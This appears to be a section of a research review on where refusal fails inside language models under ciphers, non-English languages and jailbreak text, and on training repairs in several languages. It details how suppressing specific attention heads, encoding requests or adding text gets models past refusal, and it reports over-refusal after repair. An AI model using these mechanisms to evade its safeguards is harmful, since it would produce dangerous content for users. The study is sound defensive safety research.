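A change in an internal signal matters for safety only if the reply changes too. Frank tested whether replies changed in Phi-4-mini by intervening on different groups of heads while the model responded to harmful requests. Two people scored 33 replies per condition without knowing which condition each came from, and they agreed on 194 of the 198 labels.

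| Intervention | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate head alone | 32 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| An earlier, mixed group of 26 heads | 14 |

Removing only the gate's contribution therefore has almost no effect on refusal, although later heads partly depend on it. Refusal in Phi-4-mini relies on several heads that can compensate for one another. The group of 26 heads had less effect than the group of ten, so the number of heads alone doesn't determine the effect.

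The internal measurements also predicted individual replies poorly. Across all the interventions, an internal score correlated with refusal at 0.43. When Frank compared only replies produced under the same intervention, the correlation was −0.09, with a wide margin of error. In Gemma-2-2B, intervening on a whole band of heads reduced refusals only from 30 to 29 out of 30, according to an automated check, even though the internal tests had found a gate there.

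In Qwen3-8B, a single cut-off on a sensitivity score does not explain which political prompts the model refuses. In an exploratory set of 17 prompts, it gave a factual answer to one that scored 8.19 but refused another that scored 7.76. Across 15 topics with eight questions each, it refused all eight questions about Tiananmen, one about Falun Gong and none about the other 13 topics.

### Encoded text and the gate

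Frank tested the same three models on requests written in a cipher that the prompt had taught them. The recognition signal, measured along a fixed probe direction, fell by 66% in Qwen3-8B, 70% in Gemma-2-2B and 88% in Phi-4-mini. The models mostly treated the message as a puzzle to decode and didn't refuse.

In Phi-4-mini, the encoded requests looked like harmless ones at layer 13, where the gate is. A related signal rose slightly above the harmless level at layers 24–29. Layers run in order, so the gate can't respond to a signal that forms in a later layer at the same position. This suggests that some recognition occurs, but only after the components that would normally act on it have run.

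Frank tested whether the missing gate signal mattered by copying the gate's activation from the plain version of each request into the run on the encoded version. An automated check counted refusals in 58 of 120 cases, compared with none without the copied activation. In Qwen3-8B, copying the activations of up to ten heads restored no refusals, but that test had little chance of showing a recovery because the same check found only nine refusals among Qwen's 120 replies to plain text.

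An earlier version of the study called the result "a binding failure, not a recognition failure", which would make it an action failure. The current version leaves the question open. The later signal could reflect partial understanding of the message or just the processing of unusual text. Harmless requests in the same cipher would help separate these explanations, but the layer-by-layer comparison used plain-text controls.

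The main result also comes from only one cipher. Frank tried two other encodings in Qwen, but with only eight prompts, and he doesn't generalise from them. Copying the activation does show that Phi's later layers can still produce a refusal when the input is encoded, so at least part of the failure occurs before those layers.

### Shared recognition in Sarvam-30B

The break seems to come much later when the language changes instead of the encoding. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model built for English and Indian languages. It has 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. Each layer after the first has 128 experts, and the router picks six of them for each token. The study used 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

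A probe could identify the language of a request with 99.6% accuracy at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, compared with 17% by chance. The harmfulness directions were also nearly the same in every language at layer 11, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between those languages and English. Upadhyaya and Sikdar likewise found that safety features overlap most between languages in the middle layers, although safety signals are strongest in the late layers.

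Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the gap between languages "is not a detection failure". This conclusion needs some caution, because a direction can be the same across languages while the signal along it is weaker. In their own data, the average difference between harmful and harmless requests had a length of 37.4 in English and only 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, and probes for harm were about seven percentage points more accurate in English. Aziz and colleagues similarly found lower scores in low-resource languages.

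### A refusal step at right angles

The researchers computed a second direction from the model's activations at the point where it reached a verdict, by subtracting the average for answered requests from the average for refused ones. Its cosine similarity with the harmfulness direction never exceeded 0.10 in absolute value, which suggests that harmfulness does not lead to refusal simply by growing stronger. The length of the difference between the two averages grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18.

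This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness and refusal have separate signals. The two are still related, since refused requests scored up to 0.95 standard deviations higher along the harmfulness direction than answered ones. If the scores are normally distributed, a gap of 0.95 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.75, so the harmfulness score partly predicts refusal but leaves much of it unexplained.

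To test whether the harmfulness direction could cause refusal, the researchers added it at layer 10 in a single pass. This raised the log probability of a refusal token, as read by the logit lens, by 1.7 at that layer, but the increase had disappeared by the output. When they added the direction again for every token the model generated, 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered became refusals, compared with 4% of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same size changed about 13% of the harmful cases.

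Refusal in Sarvam therefore seems to build up while the model writes its reasoning, which was mostly in English script even when the request was in an Indian language. The result may not apply to models that answer immediately. The verdict direction itself produced a refusal in at most one of five trials.

### Experts that differ by language

Kompella and Mahajan suggest that the experts could explain why shared recognition leads to uneven refusal. At each layer, they selected the ten experts whose use correlated most strongly with whether a request was harmful. They compared these sets between languages using the overlap measure that Lindsey and colleagues used for features. The average overlap between English and the Indian languages was 0.43 at layer 11, equivalent to two sets of ten sharing six experts. By layer 18 it had fallen to 0.03, about what random selection would give. The overlap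 rose and fell in the same way in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a second mixture-of-experts model.

Late layers prepare words in a particular language, so some of this decline could occur for any subject. For comparison, the researchers measured the experts that distinguish between categories of harm, whose overlap at layer 18 was 0.117, about three times the chance level. The loss is therefore greater for harmfulness than for the category of harm. But the measure only records which experts are active, and the researchers didn't test whether replacing the experts used in Hindi with those used in English improved refusal.

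*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) compares steering the whole residual stream with steering experts, and finds that more of refusal depends on components outside the expert blocks than on those inside them. Choosing experts that were especially active on harmful prompts made steering significantly more effective in only one of the models tested.

### Why attribution methods disagree

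Output attribution gave Sarvam's late layers a confusing pattern of positive and negative scores. Kompella and Mahajan therefore also used gradient attribution, which estimates a component's total effect:

T(c) = g(c) · x(c)

g(c) is the rate at which the final refusal score changes with each number in the component's output x(c). In the earlier example, the final score is the second number plus five times the first, so the early head has g = (5, 1). Its output is (1, 0), so its total effect is 5. Output attribution gave the head 0 because that method includes only the direct route to the output.

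| Component in Sarvam | Output attribution | Gradient attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in layer 17 | −3.0 | Near 0 |
| Experts in layer 18 | +2.5 | +9.5 |
| Attention in layer 18 | −2.0 | −8.9 |

Later components can cancel a component's direct effect, which may be why the experts in layer 17 matter under one method and hardly at all under the other. Gradient attribution assumes that the effect of a change is proportional to its size, which may be false for a change as large as removing the component.

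Both methods indicate that the last layer's experts push towards refusal and its attention pushes against it. Kompella and Mahajan call these the writer and the opposer. When they halved the output of the last layer's attention, the model refused 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 1 of 35 harmless requests. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 9%. When they reduced the attention output to a quarter, the model refused 37% of those harmful requests and perplexity nearly doubled.

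Strengthening the writer by doubling the output of the last layer's experts worked less well. It stopped half of the harmful replies in a set of only six, but more than doubled perplexity and produced degraded text instead of clear refusals. Changing only the heads with the strongest attribution scores did not affect refusal, though most of those replies ended before giving a verdict. As in Phi-4-mini, the effect is easier to attribute to a group of components than to any one head.

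The attribution results were partly replicated in Qwen3-30B-A3B. This model answered 28% of harmful requests in Indian languages and 7% in English. Output attribution showed almost no role for attention. Gradient attribution found an opposer in layer 40 with a score of −10.2 and a writer in layer 47 with a score of +10.2. Strengthening the experts raised refusals by at most 24 percentage points, to 59%, and the output became incoherent at higher strengths. The version tested doesn't write out its reasoning, so these experiments couldn't confirm that refusal builds up during generation.

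### Heads that stay active when refusal fails

Text added around a request can also stop a model from refusing, even when the request itself stays in plain English. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, compared harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and the same harmful requests placed inside text that made the model answer. They analysed 176 pairs for Llama-3-8B and 378 for Llama-2-7B, out of roughly 10,000 candidates.

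They traced a mid-layer refusal direction back through the earlier attention heads and scored how much each head contributed to it. To compare a head's scores on two sets of requests, they used the overlap of the distributions p₁ and p₂:

overlap = ∫ min(p₁(x), p₂(x)) dx

Overlap ranges from 0 for completely separate distributions to 1 for identical ones. The researchers counted a head as different between two sets if the overlap was below 0.5. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, an overlap below 0.5 means their averages are more than about 1.35 standard deviations apart.

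| Heads that distinguish harmful from harmless requests | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Little changed by the added text | 80 | 43 |
| Suppressed by the added text | 21 | 20 |
| Made more active by the added text | 17 | 19 |

More than 60% of the suppressed heads were in layers 0–3, while those that became more active were mostly in layers 5–12. To test the suppressed heads, the researchers pushed their outputs against the refusal direction on plain harmful requests that the models normally refused. Llama-3 then answered 99.5% of them and Llama-2 answered 83.7%. When the researchers did the same to random heads, the models answered 4.0% and 10.2%, respectively.

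This effect is stronger than the one Frank found for a single head in Phi-4-mini, but Yin and colleagues changed many heads and reversed their contribution. Their experiment shows that suppressing these heads can be enough to stop refusal. They don't claim that this is the only way added text stops refusal.

The signal in the middle layers was weaker than "robust" suggests. Adding the text to harmful requests reduced its average size by 44% in Llama-2 and 28% in Llama-3. Suppressing the heads that had become more active reduced it by a further 18% and 14%. The average also ignores sign, so activity that opposes refusal counts the same as activity that supports it.

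Some of the remaining signal may also come from heads that respond to suspicious surrounding text, whether or not the request inside it is harmful. When the researchers divided each head's score between the words of the request and the added text, the request contributed about equally to both groups of heads. The added text lowered one group's scores by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the other's by about the same amount.

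The researchers also built a detector of harmful requests from a broader set of components. In Qwen-7B, its F1 score across ten test sets was 0.860, compared with 0.506 when they treated the model's own refusals as the detector. The model's activations therefore contain information that isn't apparent from its replies. But the detector for Llama-3-8B still wrongly flagged 58% of difficult harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, compared with the 67% that the model itself refused.

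### Where the path breaks

The three lines of work place the failure at different depths:

| Study | Change to the request | Signal that remains | Where the link to refusal fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | A cipher | A weak signal after the gate in Phi-4-mini, of uncertain meaning | By the gate, in layer 13 or 17 |
| Kompella and Mahajan | An Indian language instead of English | A nearly shared harmfulness direction in the middle layers | In the last layers, as the model writes its reply |
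| Yin and colleagues | Added text in plain English | Reduced activity along the refusal direction in the middle layers | Partly in heads in the first few layers |

These findings can all be true because the studies changed the prompt in different ways. A cipher hides the words, so the model may not work out their meaning in time for the gate to respond. A Hindi translation remains readable to a model trained on Hindi, and the weakness appears later in the model's processing. Added text leaves the request intact but changes what heads pass on from the other words in the prompt.

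Frank's result is the closest to a recognition failure, at least at the layer where recognition would need to occur. Sarvam mainly shows an action failure, with a weaker signal behind it. The Llama results also favour an action failure, but less directly, because Yin and colleagues tracked a refusal direction and not a separate harmfulness direction. Their early-layer results are the hardest to interpret. They traced the direction back through up to 14 layers of attention and left out the feed-forward blocks, so it is unclear what the direction represents in layer 0.

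Most of the detailed evidence comes from models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, apart from the two mixture-of-experts models. Yin and colleagues repeated their analysis on Llama-3-70B, but with only 40 successful pairs. They found the same two groups of heads, but had to suppress about 40 heads to produce the effect they got from suppressing eight in the 8B model. Frank also found that individual heads had weaker effects in larger models, so a single gate may exist only in small models.

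Automated labels add further uncertainty to the behavioural results. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled many of the Sarvam replies. Its labels matched those from a simpler text search in 38 of 39 cases, but people didn't check them on a large scale. When people checked a sample of Frank's steering experiments, the estimated overall refusal rate rose from 57.9% to 69.7% in Phi-4-mini and from 4.7% to 7.9% in Qwen3-8B.

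## Training experiments: what repairs reveal about the cause

If a small adjustment restores refusal in a language where it was weak, the model probably already represented the harm in that language. Two such adjustments are recalibrating a classifier, which took Aziz and colleagues only 32 examples of each kind, and weakening the last layer's attention in Sarvam-30B. If refusal returns only after training on new data in the language, the model may not have represented the harm before.

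A successful repair doesn't show whether the model already had the relevant representation, because training can build one while it strengthens refusal. A failed repair may only mean that the training method was poor. A model can also seem repaired when it is refusing indiscriminately. In *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, models often refused close to half of the harmless prompts.

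To show convincingly that a repair works, researchers therefore need to test it on harmless requests in the same language or format. They also need to test it on languages or formats that the training left out, since the model can't have learned anything specific to those. Even then, the gain may come from a general improvement, as when Tülu 3's harm gap grew about equally in plain and encoded text.

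### Retraining refusal in 12 European languages

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) introduced RefusEU, a set of harmful requests in 12 languages. They classed English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese as high-resource, and Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource, although even the low-resource group has far more web text than Yoruba. Language models wrote the requests, and each request comes with a refusal and a harmful answer. The researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train models to prefer the refusal.

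The experiments started from versions of Llama 3.1 that no longer refused reliably. The standard models already refuse most of these requests, which would have made it hard to separate the effect of the new training from that of the old. Every training mixture contained 2,889 examples per language. The table gives the share of test requests that the models answered harmfully.

| Training data | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
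|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusal removed) | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard Llama, for comparison | 2.0% | 18.5% | 1.6% | 4.4% |

Training on English examples alone eliminated most harmful answers in every language. But the 70B model still gave harmful answers 19.8% of the time in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, and training on the full multilingual mixture reduced these rates to 1.5% and 0.7%. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training isn't enough. The full mixture also had 12 times as many examples, so the extra languages may not explain the whole difference.

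The 8B results support that conclusion less clearly. Although the researchers describe the full mixture as the best, English-only training left fewer harmful answers overall (2.5% compared with 3.5%). But it made the 8B model much less likely to reply in the user's language, with drops of nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. If the model was switching to English refusals, the drops fit shallow alignment. The 70B model kept replying in the user's language, and its English training carried over less well.

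Separate runs on the 8B model each used examples in a single language, with the same number of examples in every run. English examples restored refusal of Polish, Slovak, Lithuanian and Latvian requests better than examples in those languages did. A model trained only on Latvian examples still answered 35% of English requests harmfully. Refusal could therefore be restored in a language without new data in it, which suggests that the model could already represent much of the harm. But these models had refused before, so the training may have restored a link between harm and refusal that they had once learned. Refusal could be harder to repair in a language where it never worked.

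General ability hardly changed on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, where average accuracy was at most about 0.3 points below that of the models without refusal. However, the 8B model's writing became less fluent and less correct, especially in low-resource languages.

Krasnodębska and colleagues scored replies to 50 harmless tasks per language for fluency and correctness, but not for refusal. Multiple-choice accuracy doesn't measure this either, because models that must pick a letter rarely refuse. Neuwinger and colleagues later tested a public Llama 8B model trained on RefusEU and found no unsafe answers in Bengali, Swahili or Javanese, which RefusEU doesn't include. Their over-refusal results don't cover this model, so it may also refuse more harmless requests.

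### Matched harmless requests in 60 languages

Neuwinger and colleagues tested their own repair more thoroughly. They fine-tuned models on refusals and helpful answers in 44 languages, then applied DPO to the models' own replies. They tested the models in 60 languages, 16 of them absent from the safety training, and included their matched harmless requests. Each cell gives the rate before and after training.

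| Model | Unsafe answers, trained languages | Unsafe answers, untrained languages | Harmless requests refused, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2%, 1.1% | 11.0%, 2.3% | 10.3%, 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0%, 2.0% | 16.0%, 2.1% | 4.5%, 5.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3%, 2.8% | 15.1%, 3.3% | 2.7%, 19.8% |

The gains reached the untrained languages almost in full, but Olmo now refuses a fifth of the harmless requests. The threshold model can show whether training changed more than the cut-off. The distance between the harmful and harmless means, in standard deviations, is

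d = Φ⁻¹(harmful refused) − Φ⁻¹(harmless refused)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share back into a position on the normal curve. Across all languages, Olmo's unsafe answers fell from 21.5% to 2.9%. If every other reply to a harmful request counts as a refusal, then

before: Φ⁻¹(0.785) − Φ⁻¹(0.027) ≈ 0.79 + 1.93 = 2.72

after: Φ⁻¹(0.971) − Φ⁻¹(0.198) ≈ 1.90 + 0.85 = 2.75

The distance barely changes for Olmo, so a lower cut-off could account for its entire improvement. The distance rises from about 2.7 to 3.7 for Llama and from 2.5 to 3.7 for Apertus, which suggests that these models also became better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. The figures are rough because they average over many languages and some of the "harmless" requests still sound harmful.

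The repair also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, from 84.0% to 68.5% in Llama and from 83.0% to 76.2% in Olmo.

### Shared safety pathways

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Who Bridges Safety?* that harmful requests in weaker languages fail to reach the components that produce refusal in English. To find these components, they scored individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks by how much each contributed to refusals, and discarded those that also ranked highly for ordinary answers. They did this separately in English and nine other languages.

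They then linked two neurons in neighbouring layers if the neurons were active together unusually often on harmful requests, or if changing the first affected the second more than changing a random neuron did. The links for one language form its safety pathways, and those it has in common with English are the shared pathways.

Disabling the shared pathways raised the rate of harmful answers from 31% to 53% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 33% to 92% in Qwen3-8B, while disabling random ones had almost no effect. Disabling all of a language's safety pathways raised the rate in Qwen less, to 83%.

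For the repair, Miao and colleagues fine-tuned each model on harmful requests paired with refusals, in English and in translation. They updated only the parameters in the English pathways, between 0.46% and 0.71% of each model. On a translated version of AdvBench, Llama's rate of harmful answers fell from 40.1% to 2.1% in Bengali and from 48.6% to 1.4% in Swahili. On MultiJail, another set of harmful requests, it fell from 49.5% to 10.8% in Bengali and from 37.8% to 5.7% in Swahili.

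Even 0.71% of Llama is about 57 million parameters, so this isn't necessarily a small adjustment. The researchers also trained an equal number of randomly chosen pathways. These are the average rates of harmful answers on MultiJail:

| Model | Before | Random pathways trained | Safety pathways trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.9% | 9.6% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9% | 9.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 26.9% | 8.3% |

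In Llama, training random pathways produced 85% of the improvement, so the training data mattered far more than where the changes were made. Location mattered much more in Gemma and Qwen, though the Qwen result is less certain because another comparison in the study gives its starting rate as 15.2%.

Miao and colleagues' mathematical analysis shows why the choice of training data matters for interpreting a repair. Let g(E) and g(B) be the gradients for English and Bengali refusals on the shared pathways, η the size of the training step and α the weight of the Bengali examples. To first order, the error on Bengali refusals changes by

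ΔL(B) ≈ −η (g(B) · g(E) + α‖g(B)‖²)

The first term is the effect of the English examples on Bengali, and the second is the effect of the Bengali examples themselves. If g(E) = (2, 0) and g(B) = (0, 2), the first term is 0 and the second is 4α, so Bengali improves without any transfer. A repair that uses both languages therefore can't show that refusal transferred from English.

Training Gemma on English alone reduced its rate of harmful answers on MultiJail from 12.3% to 3.9%, close to the 2.3% it reached when trained on all the languages. Qwen's rate was 23.4% after English-only training, compared with 8.3% after training on all the languages. Gemma could apparently apply much of its English refusal training to other languages, while Qwen needed examples in them.

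In another test, the researchers left one language at a time out of Gemma's training data. Harmful answers still fell in the missing language, from 10.2% to 1.9% in Korean and from 13.0% to 7.3% in Bengali.

The evidence on harmless requests is weaker. On XSTest, a set of English prompts, refusals of safe requests fell from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen. Refusals on a multilingual knowledge test stayed below 1%, but exam questions are unlikely to trigger refusals. Neither test measures how often the repaired models refuse harmless Bengali requests that resemble harmful ones.

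### The safety kernel

Miao and colleagues chose neurons by their contribution to refusal. Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Kernel*, chose them by how they respond to the request, which is closer to a test of recognition. For each neuron, let Δ be its average activation on unsafe prompts minus its average on safe ones, and ρ the typical spread within each group. The score is

score = z(Δ/ρ) + z(Δ)

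where z puts each quantity on a common scale within one part of the model. The first term rewards a clean separation of the groups and the second a large difference.

The researchers kept the 5,000 highest-scoring neurons in each of six languages: English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali. The neurons that made the top 5,000 in every language form the safety kernel, which contains 0.12% of the neurons considered in Qwen3-8B and 0.15% in Llama-3.1-8B. Some neurons therefore respond to unsafe prompts even in Bengali, where Llama often fails to refuse.

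In one experiment that required no training, the researchers averaged the kernel's activations during English and Chinese refusals and added the average while the model processed other languages. Harmful answers fell from 20.2% to 12.0% in Qwen, from 36.0% to 30.7% in Llama and from 5.2% to 3.2% in Gemma-2-9B. Because the weights stayed the same, this is better evidence of what the models could already do than a repair that changes them, but it restored only part of the missing refusal.

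The full repair used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. These matrices could change only the outputs of the kernel's neurons. The table compares the results with those for other choices of neurons. MultiJail measures harmful answers, and MGSM, a multilingual set of maths problems, measures ability.

| Neurons whose output could change | Harmful answers, Qwen | Harmful answers, Llama | Maths accuracy, Qwen | Maths accuracy, Llama |
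|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 16.4% | 26.5% | 56.0% | 47.0% |
| All (standard LoRA) | 5.5% | 4.7% | 44.4% | 38.1% |
| Same number as the kernel, chosen in English | 8.3% | 6.8% | 45.0% | 43.9% |
| On any of the six lists | 6.4% | 4.9% | 58.5% | 46.2% |
| Safety kernel | 7.5% | 5.3% | 58.0% | 46.1% |

The kernel's main advantage is preserving maths ability. It reduces harmful answers slightly less than standard LoRA does, and only 0.8 to 1.5 points more than an equally large set of neurons chosen in English. That small difference is weak evidence that neurons shared by all six languages are especially important for refusal.

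Xie and colleagues also compared their method with earlier repairs on Llama, averaging MultiJail results over four languages. Their method reduced harmful answers from 29.4% to 4.4%. SS-Neuron, which trains neurons that English shares with each other language, also reduced them to 4.4%, compared with 5.1% for MPO and 12.1% for DPO. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) describes MPO as narrowing the differences in training reward between high-resource and low-resource languages.

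Such small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better. Xie and colleagues report the same DPO results on translated AdvBench as Miao and colleagues, but their starting rates for Llama in Bengali are very different, at 72.9% and 40.1% respectively.

The repair also reduced harmful answers in five languages that were not used to choose the kernel, from 18.7% to 4.8% in Llama and from 14.4% to 9.0% in Qwen. Xie and colleagues say only that the fine-tuning data covered "multiple languages", so it may have included some of these five. They didn't measure refusals of harmless requests. The maths and knowledge scores make blanket refusal unlikely, but the repaired models could still refuse more of the harmless requests that sound harmful.

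### Training a model to match its own replies

Consistency training uses a model's reply to one version of a request as the target for another version. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two forms of it on Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Let x be a plain request, x′ the same request with misleading text added, and y the model's original reply to x. The first method trains the output by minimising

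L = −log p(y | x′)

The second trains the activations by minimising the average, over layers and token positions, of

‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖²

where h₀ comes from the model before training. It compares only the tokens at the end that both prompts share.

Before training anything, the researchers took activations from Gemma 2 2B's runs on plain questions and copied them into its runs on questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. The model then resisted the suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. The model therefore already had the ability to resist, and the added text had interfered with it.

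When the added text surrounded a harmful request, training the outputs reduced harmful answers more than training the activations did, but training the activations barely affected refusals of harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues stress that consistency training strengthens existing good behaviour and doesn't teach new behaviour of that kind. It could still teach a model to recognise harm in the altered request, so its success doesn't prove that the original problem was an action failure.

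A similar approach can work across languages. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), in which a model acts as its own teacher, trained on four of its ten test languages and reports that the gains extended to the other six. In *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), training on some prompt formats likewise made answers agree more often in formats not used in training, although that study didn't concern refusal.

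Transfer between different kinds of problem is less reliable. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that output training on disguised harmful requests also made a model less likely to defer to users' wrong opinions. But activation-based methods increased the distress-like replies that one model gave after repeated rejection.

Consistency training also depends on the original reply being good. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) warns that it can reinforce faults a model already has. In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.3-70B gave more unsafe answers to the original English requests than to translated ones, so training it to match its English replies could make it less safe in other languages.

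### How harmless training can erode refusal

Training that damages refusal can also provide evidence about its cause. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) studied distillation, which trains a small "student" model to match the token probabilities of a larger "teacher". They trained students on harmless instructions, either in the usual chat template or as plain text without the template's markers, and then tested every student in the chat template.

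The harmful-answer rates below are for the original student, the student trained without the template and the student trained with it, in that order. The last column gives the cosine similarity between each trained student's refusal direction and the original student's.

| Student | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | Similarity of refusal direction, without and with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2%, 29.8%, 39.8% | 26.7%, 27.4%, 30.9% | 0.97, 0.75 |
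| Gemma-2-2B | 11.6%, 14.3%, 19.6% | 16.0%, 19.2%, 51.4% | 0.99, 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7%, 17.8%, 30.8% | 36.3%, 34.9%, 41.0% | 0.99, 0.54 |

Training with the template eroded refusal and changed the refusal direction more than training without it in all three models. Budathoki and colleagues suggest that safety training ties refusal to the markers of a conversation. Training on many harmless replies after the same markers could weaken that link. This would be an action failure, but recognition may have suffered too, because in Gemma the average difference between harmful and harmless requests along the refusal direction also halved.

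The researchers' comparison doesn't support their claim that the student's template is the main driver. When only the student used the template, Llama gave harmful answers to 13.4% of HarmBench requests, close to the original 12.2%. The rate reached 39.8% only when the teacher used it as well.

Training with the template also led to a larger improvement on ordinary instructions. The study measured this by comparing replies with reference answers, and it didn't report how often the model refused harmless requests.

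When Gemma was tested on HarmBench without the template, its rate of harmful answers rose from 17.8% to 34.8% after training without the template, but only to 27.6% after training with it. Some of the apparent protection from plain-text training therefore came from testing the model in a different format from the one used in training.

*Lost in Refusal* (2026), a study of fine-tuning on harmless multilingual data, recommends repeating safety tests in every language a model will serve, including those absent from the training data. It also suggests adding copies of a few dozen of the model's own refusals to the data, then measuring how many more harmless requests the model refuses.
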